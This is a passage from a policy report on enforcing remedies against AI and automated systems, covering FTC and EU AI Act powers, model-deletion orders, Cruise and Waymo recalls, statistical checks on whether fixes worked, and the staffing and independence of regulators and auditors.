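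Remedies that rely on users tend to be weak. In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 past remedies to advise lawyers and courts in cases about social media and chatbots. They report that most people keep a company's default settings, and that frequent requests for consent lead users to stop thinking about their answers. They also found no evidence that staff training, which many FTC orders require, improves product design, and they left it off their list of recommended remedies.

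### Recovering money in the United States

The FTC used to recover money for first violations mainly by suing in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows permanent injunctions. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section does not allow courts to order refunds or take a company's profits. Morrison Foerster (2021) reports that a lower court had upheld a $1.27 billion award against a payday-loan business.

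Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes a slower route that remains. The FTC must first obtain a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings, then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The pharmacy chain's advertisement became false because of a software update, so the chain might keep its customers' money unless the FTC could show that its managers knew, for example by using the engineer's warning as evidence.

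The FTC can skip the administrative stage if a company broke one of its specific rules, such as the 2024 rule against fake reviews. Companies can also agree to pay, as DoNotPay and Cox Media Group did. But a company that knows the FTC faces a long legal process has less reason to offer a large payment.

Civil penalties are fines that go to the government. The FTC can seek them from a company that violates an existing order, knowingly breaks an FTC rule, or knowingly does something the agency has already ruled unlawful in a contested case against someone else. It can't seek them for most other first violations of Section 5. State laws often allow penalties for a first violation, so a state may be able to punish conduct that the FTC can only order a company to stop. Chapman and colleagues cite a New Mexico jury's order that Meta pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children.

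### Fines and withdrawal under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets three main levels of fine. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

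National authorities can also act against the product. Withdrawal stops a company from supplying more copies, while a recall takes existing copies out of service. If an authority finds that a high-risk system breaks the rules, it can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the others. They then have three months to object, and if none does, they must take similar measures.

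An EU authority could therefore remove a hiring tool from the market without first getting a court's approval, though the company could appeal. The FTC would normally need a settlement, an administrative order or an injunction to do the same. For now the FTC has more to enforce, because the EU's duties for hiring tools do not begin until December 2027.

### Deleting a model

A company that trained a model on unlawfully obtained data can delete the data and still profit from the model. The FTC has dealt with this by requiring companies to destroy the model too. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition, which it had switched on by default for most of them. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had used their photos to develop facial recognition software for business customers, and had kept the photos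 of people who closed their accounts.

The final order, in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos from closed accounts, and the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived from users' photos without their consent. It also had to destroy any model or algorithm it had developed wholly or partly with users' photos.

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms in March 2022. The US government alleged that its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. WW agreed to delete the data, destroy the algorithms it had built with them and pay a $1.5 million penalty. Everalbum had paid nothing, but the government could seek a penalty from WW because the case involved the children's privacy rule.

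Both orders relied mainly on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Lying in such a statement is a crime, but nobody can search every laptop, backup and customer's server for a forgotten copy. Investigators can ask for training records and storage logs, and interview the engineers. They can also test whether a replacement model recognises the forbidden photos unusually well, although a model that doesn't may still have been trained on them.

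A large general model would be much harder to delete. If 0.1% of its training data were unlawful, an order worded like Everalbum's would require the developer to destroy the whole model, including abilities that did not come from that data. Retraining without the data is the surest remedy, but it could be very expensive. Developers can instead try to remove the data's influence from the finished model (unlearning). This is cheaper, but a model that no longer repeats the data may still contain much of what it learned from them.

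Copies make the problem worse. If the developer has published the model's weights, an order against the developer does not bind most people who downloaded them. Other companies may also have trained their own models on the model's answers. Where a company collected data unlawfully, Chapman and colleagues recommend that it delete the data or give up what it gained from them. Giving up the gains is more realistic for a widely copied model, but *AMG Capital* makes that remedy difficult for the FTC to obtain.

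### The Cruise crash and recall

Among AI systems, driverless cars have the most complete public record of recalls. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres).

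Cruise met state officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the company did not mention the dragging and showed a video that ended before it. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Later, a law firm that Cruise hired found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise employees who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

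The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped driverless trips across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its crash reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal case about a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

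The suspension took three weeks and the recall about five, while the penalties took a year or more. California could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate, whereas the pharmacy's chatbot needs none. The recall dealt with only part of the problem, because an update could change what the car did after a crash but not whether officials could trust Cruise to describe the next one fully.

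### Waymo's recalls

A software recall rarely requires anyone to return a car. Ordinary recalls depend on drivers visiting a garage, but Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, owns all its cars and can update every one. The recall may even come after the repair. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions and shows that Waymo had finished updating the cars more than four months before the recall. The formal recall still put the fault and the claimed repair on the public record.

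Waymo's next recall concerned a fault that one of its updates had caused. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses. In September 2025 the company changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and those cars drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo sent out a repair between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault had caused no collisions.

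In November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents of the company's cars illegally passing school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations that school year, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

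At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote human assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November repair could have worked as intended without preventing this incident.

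In November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The hazard therefore persisted, but the repair may still have had some effect. The faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the repair may have been longer. To judge the repair's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but schools close for the summer and violations lead to citations only when somebody catches them.

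In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company limited freeway driving until it had improved how it handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

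Eleven more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and the company then halted freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and reported no collisions or injuries. Waymo was still working on the repair, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

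The hazard came back, though the software fault may have been different. A car can enter a closed lane because its software fails to recognise the closure or gives priority to avoiding something else. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates to the DMV that its corrective action is effective. This puts the burden of proof on Waymo, so the DMV does not have to wait for another incident to learn that the repair failed.

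### Calculating whether a fix worked

Suppose a system failed 12 times in its last million uses. The developer updates it, and the next 250,000 uses produce no failures. At the old rate, we would expect three. If failures are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none when m are expected is e^(−m). Here that is e^(−3), or about 5%, so the regulator has fairly good evidence that something changed.

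The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the number of earlier failures was also partly due to chance. If the update did nothing, each of the 12 failures had an 80% chance of occurring in the first million of the 1.25 million uses. The chance that all 12 did so is 0.8^12, or about 7%.

A partial repair could also produce the same result. If the update only halved the failure rate, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 250,000 uses. A tester would need about 2.5 million uses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, to 1.2 per million or lower.

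Some faults are too rare to check this way. Cruise estimated that, before its repair, a collision like the one in October 2023, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, the company would have needed 30 million miles without a repeat to check the repair, about six times the distance its driverless cars had covered. Investigators have to test such a repair by simulating the crash and many variations of it.

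### When a before-and-after comparison misleads

The calculation assumes that people use the system the same way before and after the update. Suppose every failure involves a customer who takes three or more medicines. These customers ask 4% of the questions, and the system fails on 300 per million of them, which gives the overall rate of 12 per million. If many of these customers switch to a human pharmacist after reading about the problem, and their share of questions falls to 1%, the overall rate drops to three per million even if the update repaired nothing. The chance of no failures in 250,000 uses is then 47%. A regulator can avoid mistaking this drop for a repair by comparing failure rates for the same kind of question before and after the update.

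Route changes matter for the same reason. A driverless car that stays off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone, so a clean record during the restriction is no evidence that its software can handle one safely.

Failures also come in clusters. The 13 construction-zone entries described in Waymo's July recall report happened on only three days, because several cars met the same closures. An analyst who treats them as 13 independent events will be too confident that a quiet month means the repair worked. A safer measure is the share of road closures at which at least one car failed.

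Timing can also mislead, because regulators tend to step in after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. The best protection is a comparison group. Chapman and colleagues recommend "universal holdouts", in which a company withholds its product changes from a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. That is reasonable for a news feed, but nobody should leave a random group of patients with a chatbot known to give dangerous advice. The developer can instead run the old and new versions on the same recorded questions without showing patients the answers.

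### How remedies fail

A successful fix can move the harm somewhere else. If the pharmacy's chatbot refuses all questions about medicines, some customers will ask a general chatbot that has no drug database. If Waymo's cars leave the freeway for city streets, they meet more pedestrians and cyclists. Regulators should therefore track total injuries as well as the failure that prompted the order.

An order can also fail because nobody checks compliance properly. Under a 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to examine its privacy controls every two years. The assessor, PwC, reported that the controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about its users, later found to number tens of millions. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5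 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. A monitor paid by the company needs its own access to the evidence, and agency staff need to read the monitor's reports critically.

Suspensions deprive people of a service they use. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they might not stop for flooded roads, and temporarily kept them away from high-risk places, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). About two weeks later it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. The next day it also paused freeway service because of construction zones, and Bay Area riders lost freeway trips to the airport, according to SFist (2026). Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, a long suspension of the whole service could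 cause more injuries than it prevents, because many riders would travel with human drivers instead. A ban on freeways alone avoids much of that risk.

### How much courts should redesign products

Chapman and colleagues argue that payments alone are unlikely to make social media and chatbots safer, because large companies can easily absorb them. They want courts to combine payments with design changes, tools for users, and oversight by an independent monitor. They write as advocates, and one of the three organisations behind the paper, Tech Justice Law, represents people suing OpenAI. Their best evidence comes from industries such as tobacco, where damages failed to change how companies behaved. Settlements usually impose many added measures at once, so it is less clear which of them worked.

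The economist W. Kip Viscusi made the opposing case about the American tobacco settlement in *Regulation through Litigation* (2002). He argued that lawyers had negotiated what amounted to taxes and regulations without a vote by legislators, and that policies made this way receive less public scrutiny than ordinary rules. The objection also applies to AI settlements, in which a company may accept years of design rules even though no court has found its product defective. It is weaker where lawmakers have set no rules, because without a settlement a dangerous product may stay as it is.

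Viscusi's objection is strongest against broad orders. A court could require the pharmacy chain to block questions about medicines whenever its database is disconnected, and anyone with the logs could check whether it obeyed. Chapman and colleagues also want companies to align their performance targets and staff pay with the aims of the remedy. A judge would find that requirement much harder to define, and a monitor could spend years arguing with the company about whether it had complied.

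## Staff, powers and money that oversight requires

If a court orders a pharmacy chain to fix its chatbot, somebody has to read the chatbot's logs to check whether the chain complies. That person needs technical skill, a legal right to the logs and a salary. Each kind of oversight needs a different mix of these.

| Task | Skills | Access and data | Legal powers | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
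| Safety evaluation | AI engineering, statistics, knowledge of the harm | The version in use, its instructions and filters, a sample of logs | A right to test the system, or the company's consent | Weeks to months | Specialists' pay and computing |
| Discrimination audit | Statistics, employment or credit law | Every applicant's score, outcome, race and sex, and the cut-off | A duty on companies to keep records, and a right to demand them | Days to weeks once the records arrive | Analysts' pay |
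| Consumer enforcement | Investigation, law, economics, some engineering | Advertisements, test results, staff messages, logs | Compulsory demands and the power to sue | Months to years | Lawyers, above all in contested cases |
| Injury suit | Trial law, medicine, software design | The victim's records, the product's logs and design documents | Court-ordered disclosure | Years | Lawyers and experts, long before any award |

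Grading can be the easy part of a safety evaluation. A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each of 2,000 chatbot answers finishes in about 67 hours. It is harder to find engineers who can restore the right version of the chatbot and build a realistic test around it. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice for the team that enforces the AI Act, lists ten technical specialisms, including security, model evaluation and computing hardware. It also seeks lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to track deadlines and flag missed ones. If a company is a month late in providing access to a model and nobody notices, the engineers can't test it.

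A discrimination audit needs less specialised staff but far more complete data. The EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) shows that the agency spent $236 million investigating and resolving 90,743 private-sector charges in the fiscal year ending 30 September 2025, or about $2,600 each. That would not pay for a statistician to reanalyse an employer's hiring data. The EEOC expects its planned cases against diversity programmes to need expert witnesses and large sets of selection data. Cases about hiring software need the same, so the agency could use this capacity for both if its leaders chose to.

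Consumer enforcement takes more staff and money when a claim is harder to check. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found 53%. One advertisement and one test supplied most of the evidence. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic will take far more staff time. In fiscal 2025 the FTC filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court and nine in its own administrative system. Its budget provides 438 posts for direct consumer protection work, or about nine for each new complaint, though many of those staff do other work.

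Injury suits need no government investigators, but somebody has to pay for the case in advance. If a lawyer expects to spend $400,000 on a case, has a 30% chance of winning and would keep a third of the award, the award must be at least $4 million for the lawyer to break even. Lawyers will therefore take cases about deaths and turn away most people with small losses, even when the evidence is good.

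### What five reviewers can do in a year

Suppose a state agency has five reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 8,000 hours in total. The FTC's budget request for fiscal 2027 comes to about $361,000 per position, including rent and support. At that rate, the team costs $1.8 million a year, or $225 an hour.

| Type of work | Hours each | Most the team could do in a year | Cost each | What it can find |
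|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 4 | 2,000 | $900 | Missing audits, missing dates, impossible figures |
| Data reanalysis | 80 | 100 | $18,000 | Wrong calculations, gaps hidden by pooling |
| Technical investigation | 1,500 | 5 | $338,000 | The cause of a fault, and what the company knew |

Random document checks are the best way to learn how common violations are. Suppose 10,000 employers use hiring tools and the agency checks 500 at random. If 100 of them have broken the rules, the true rate is probably within about 3.4 percentage points of 20%. Checking 2,000 would narrow the margin to 1.6 points but take another 6,000 hours, which is three-quarters of the team's working hours for the year.

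Those extra checks would help deter employers from skipping audits, because each employer's chance of a check would rise from 5% to 20%. If skipping an audit saves an employer $20,000, the fine has to exceed $400,000 to deter it when the chance is 5%, and $100,000 when it is 20%. But a document check catches only what is visible on paper, so an employer with a tidy report and a wrong cut-off score would pass every time.

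An agency that reanalyses employers' data will find more violations if it starts from complaints. If it finds a violation in one of every four complaint cases, compared with one in 20 employers chosen at random, 100 reanalyses would find 25 violations instead of five. The agency would still miss employers whose applicants do not know that software scored them, so it should also choose some cases at random.

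A large investigation makes sense when many companies depend on one product. In the study by Bommasani and colleagues, hiring software from pymetrics served 156 employers. Reanalysing each employer's data separately would take 12,480 hours, while one investigation of the vendor might take 1,500. But the vendor may fight the investigation. If that doubles the work to 3,000 hours, the case would use more than a third of the team's year, and it may end in a settlement that leaves the facts unproved.

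A sensible plan might combine 500 random document checks, 37 reanalyses and two technical investigations, for a total of 7,960 hours. Ten of the reanalyses could cover employers that had passed the document check, to find out how often a clean report is wrong.

### Why an inventory comes first

An agency cannot draw a random sample of AI systems without a list of them. New York City's experience with its own agencies shows how hard it is to compile one. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller found that city agencies, including the police and the child welfare service, had no consistent approach to governing AI. A follow-up audit published on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's three recommendations.

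Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the audit also found the city had no agreed definition of AI and had not finished its work on approving tools and monitoring their accuracy and bias. An agency that regards its scoring formula as ordinary software will leave it off the inventory, and nobody will test it.

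City officials replied that their annual report in March 2026 listed a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting, greater use of AI, or both. Without an independent check, the city cannot tell which. The city could compare agencies' lists with their purchasing records. This would reveal many products that vendors sold as AI, but not tools that staff built themselves.

A useful entry would name the vendor, the version, the decision the tool affects, the number of people it affects each year and the official responsible. Reviewers could then start with a tool that screens 200,000 benefit claims rather than one that sorts office email. The city must also create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by late summer the city had budgeted six posts and announced little else. *State audit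 warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) describes an earlier Comptroller's audit that found no inventory of state agencies' AI systems either.

### Current staff and budgets

| Agency | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | 1,224 in fiscal 2025; 1,100 approved for fiscal 2026 | $383.6 million for fiscal 2026 |
| EEOC | 2,027 in fiscal 2025; 1,803 planned for fiscal 2026 | $435.4 million for fiscal 2026 |
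| EU AI Office | More than 140 by mid-2026 | €46.5 million, as reported in autumn 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in August 2025 | £100 million at its start in 2023 |

The two American figures are in full-time equivalents and cover each agency's whole mission, of which AI is a small part. About half of the FTC's staff work on competition. Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026) gives the approved level for fiscal 2026 as 1,100 posts. The FTC asked for 1,183 posts and $426.7 million for fiscal 2027. Chairman Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the increase would pay for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. MLex did not list AI engineers among the hires.

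The FTC also has to check whether defendants in past cases are obeying its orders. In fiscal 2025 it reviewed more than 360 matters involving about 1,700 defendants. Its consumer enforcement division has 59 budgeted posts, so even if those staff did nothing else, each would have about six matters to follow.

The EEOC received 88,201 private-sector charges in fiscal 2025 and filed 94 lawsuits, roughly one for every 940 charges. Its staff has shrunk. AFGE, a union that represents federal workers, puts the number at 1,814 at the end of that year. The agency's own figure of 2,027 is higher, probably because it averages the whole year. The EEOC Office of Inspector General attributes the losses partly to retirements and a government resignation program, and lists managing with fewer people among the agency's main challenges. The White House requested $455 million for the EEOC for fiscal 2027, but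 Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026) reports a rival proposal of $379.5 million.

In Europe, the AI Office supervises the most capable models with a small team. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply before August 2026 that the safety unit had over 40 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number at 36 on 28 July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. The Commission's recruitment notice mentions about 40 contract posts for 2027, subject to the budget, which may overlap with those 38. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain calls for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually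 Have?*, so even a team of 80 would be half the recommended minimum.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the EU AI Office, about 90 in August 2025, but it cannot fine a company or demand its documents. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the institute's faster growth partly to higher pay and to its freedom to hire most nationalities, while the AI Office must hire EU citizens. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In March 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

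Under the EU AI Act, member countries had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments, found that by 17 June 2026 nine of the 27 countries had named both, 12 had made partial progress, including France and Germany, and six had named neither. The institute counts Denmark among the nine, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country had still not appointed a national supervisor. Denmark's implementing law may cover only some of the Act's duties.

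The count of these authorities does not show how many have funding. The AI Act requires governments to give them adequate staff and funds but sets no minimum. They can obtain a provider's data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. But an authority without an engineer could be unable to read the source code of the supermarket's hiring tool.

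### Political control of agencies

A 1914 law let presidents remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes the reason given, that her service was "inconsistent with [the Trump] Administration's priorities". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on removal was unconstitutional. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026).

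Supporters of the ruling argue that officials who can punish companies should answer to someone voters elected. Opponents object that a company under investigation can now take its case to the White House, and a commissioner who resists may lose the job. In a separate case, the Court did not let the president dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Court therefore still protects some officials from dismissal, but not those who lead the agency investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

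The ruling may also remove a source of internal criticism, because a president who can dismiss minority commissioners need not tolerate their dissents. Ferguson was in the minority when he dissented from the Rytr order in 2024, and a year later his reasoning became FTC policy. In April 2026, only two of the FTC's five commissioner seats were filled.

Governments changed agencies' priorities long before the ruling, and both agencies now state their loyalties openly. The FTC's budget request seeks money "to effectively pursue President Trump's agenda", including action against censorship by technology companies and the protection of children online. The focus on children could support cases about chatbots. The EEOC promises to pursue unlawful diversity programmes and bias against American workers, and has closed complaints based only on disparate impact.

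Vacancies can stop cases even when the law and the budget stay the same. The EEOC lost its quorum in January 2025, when the president dismissed two commissioners, and did not regain it until November. In the meantime it could file routine suits but not new systemic ones, which challenge practices affecting many workers. Lawmakers can limit the damage by giving state attorneys general and injured people their own right to sue. They can also require an agency to publish its reasons for closing a major investigation.

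### Auditors and their clients

An employer that dislikes an auditor's findings can hire someone else next year, which gives auditors a reason to report favorably. The best evidence on how to correct this incentive comes from pollution audits. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants polluted less.

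New York City could follow the experiment by collecting a fee from each employer that uses a hiring tool and assigning the auditor itself. The experiment changed several things at once, so the city might not get the same result if it dropped the rechecks. Rechecking a chatbot's behaviour is also harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney, though recalculating an impact ratio is easier than either.

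Accreditation would let an authority refuse or remove incompetent auditors. In 2002, after the Enron fraud, Congress created a board that inspects the firms auditing company accounts and can bar them. Accountants already had detailed standards by then, but AI auditors have far fewer, and two competent ones can still disagree about whether to pool employers' data or how to handle missing records. Accrediting auditors before settling such questions could reward neat paperwork rather than competence. An authority could begin by banning financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit. It could also repeat a sample of audits and publish how often the results differ.

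Making auditors liable would give them a reason to refuse bad data. One New York audit used scores from a random-number function, and a rejected applicant who relied on it might reasonably want compensation from the auditor. American courts have been reluctant to let outsiders sue accountants for mere carelessness, because the number of people who rely on a report can be very large. A small AI auditor facing such claims might turn away difficult clients or write reports too vague to be proved wrong. Liability only for reckless or knowingly false reports would avoid most of these problems, but would leave victims of ordinary mistakes without a claim against the auditor.

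### Staff who move between laboratories and regulators

Governments need people who have built advanced models, and most of those people have worked for the companies that governments oversee. Transformer's examples are Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the UK institute, and Simon Möller, who joined the AI Office from Google. These recruits know which records a company keeps and which explanations are implausible. They may also have friends at the company, own shares in it or go on to work there.

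Low pay makes the last of these more likely. Transformer found AI Office salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in autumn 2025, while technical staff at leading companies can earn more than $1 million. The Commission's new enforcement posts start with one-year contracts and last at most six years, so many of the people investigating AI companies will soon be looking for work. The Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to them. Strict rules might require them to sell shares, stay out of cases involving a former employer and wait a year before joining a company they had investigated. But each restriction also shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Permanent posts with better pay would give investigators less reason to seek jobs at these companies, but would cost more.

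### Ways to add capacity

**A new regulator** could set its own pay scales and bring scarce experts together. Spain created an AI agency in 2023, and Poland's government has proposed a new commission. In the United States, all three major proposals before Congress would put a regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each provides for evaluations and would let the government block a dangerous model. But a new body needs time to hire, and one inside a cabinet department would be under the president's control.

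The proposals differ in how much work they would create for the regulator. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The regulator would have to review every such model, including harmless ones, and a shortage of staff would delay releases. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to enforce. It would also have to rely more on its own judgment about what is dangerous, and companies could challenge that judgment in court.

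**Specialist units in existing agencies** can use the powers and knowledge those agencies already have. Ireland has named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, and Finland's include its medicines agency, which would understand the pharmacy chatbot better than a general AI regulator. The drawback is duplication. If each of Ireland's 15 bodies hired three AI specialists, the country would need 45, and some might see only one serious case a year.

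A shared technical team would need fewer people than separate teams, because it could send the same engineers to the medicines agency in March and the equality commission in June. This is probably the cheapest improvement for a small country or an American state, but it works only if agencies ask for help. The department enforcing New York City's bias-audit law did not use the technical experts the city had in another office. A law requiring agencies to consult the team in any case about software would fix that, if the team had enough time to respond.

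**Licensed private auditors** could add capacity without much public spending, since companies would pay them. But licensing doesn't create expertise, and Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most capable models as even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. Licensing seems better suited to audits of hiring tools, which many statisticians could do, than to tests for dangerous abilities.

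Evaluators inside companies learn things that document requests would not reveal. Those now at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, so some victims could recover damages without a public agency's help. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

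Resident evaluators may come to share the company's view. A 2009 internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators between companies every two years would help, though each would spend some of that time learning how a new company works.

All of these options need a reliable source of money. The FTC expects fees, mostly from companies that report mergers, to cover 71% of its 2027 budget request. It also expects merger fees to fall by $24 million and has asked Congress to make up the difference. A levy on AI developers would also raise less in a bad year for the industry, when struggling companies might be most tempted to cut their safety teams. A reserve built up in good years would let the regulator keep its engineers.
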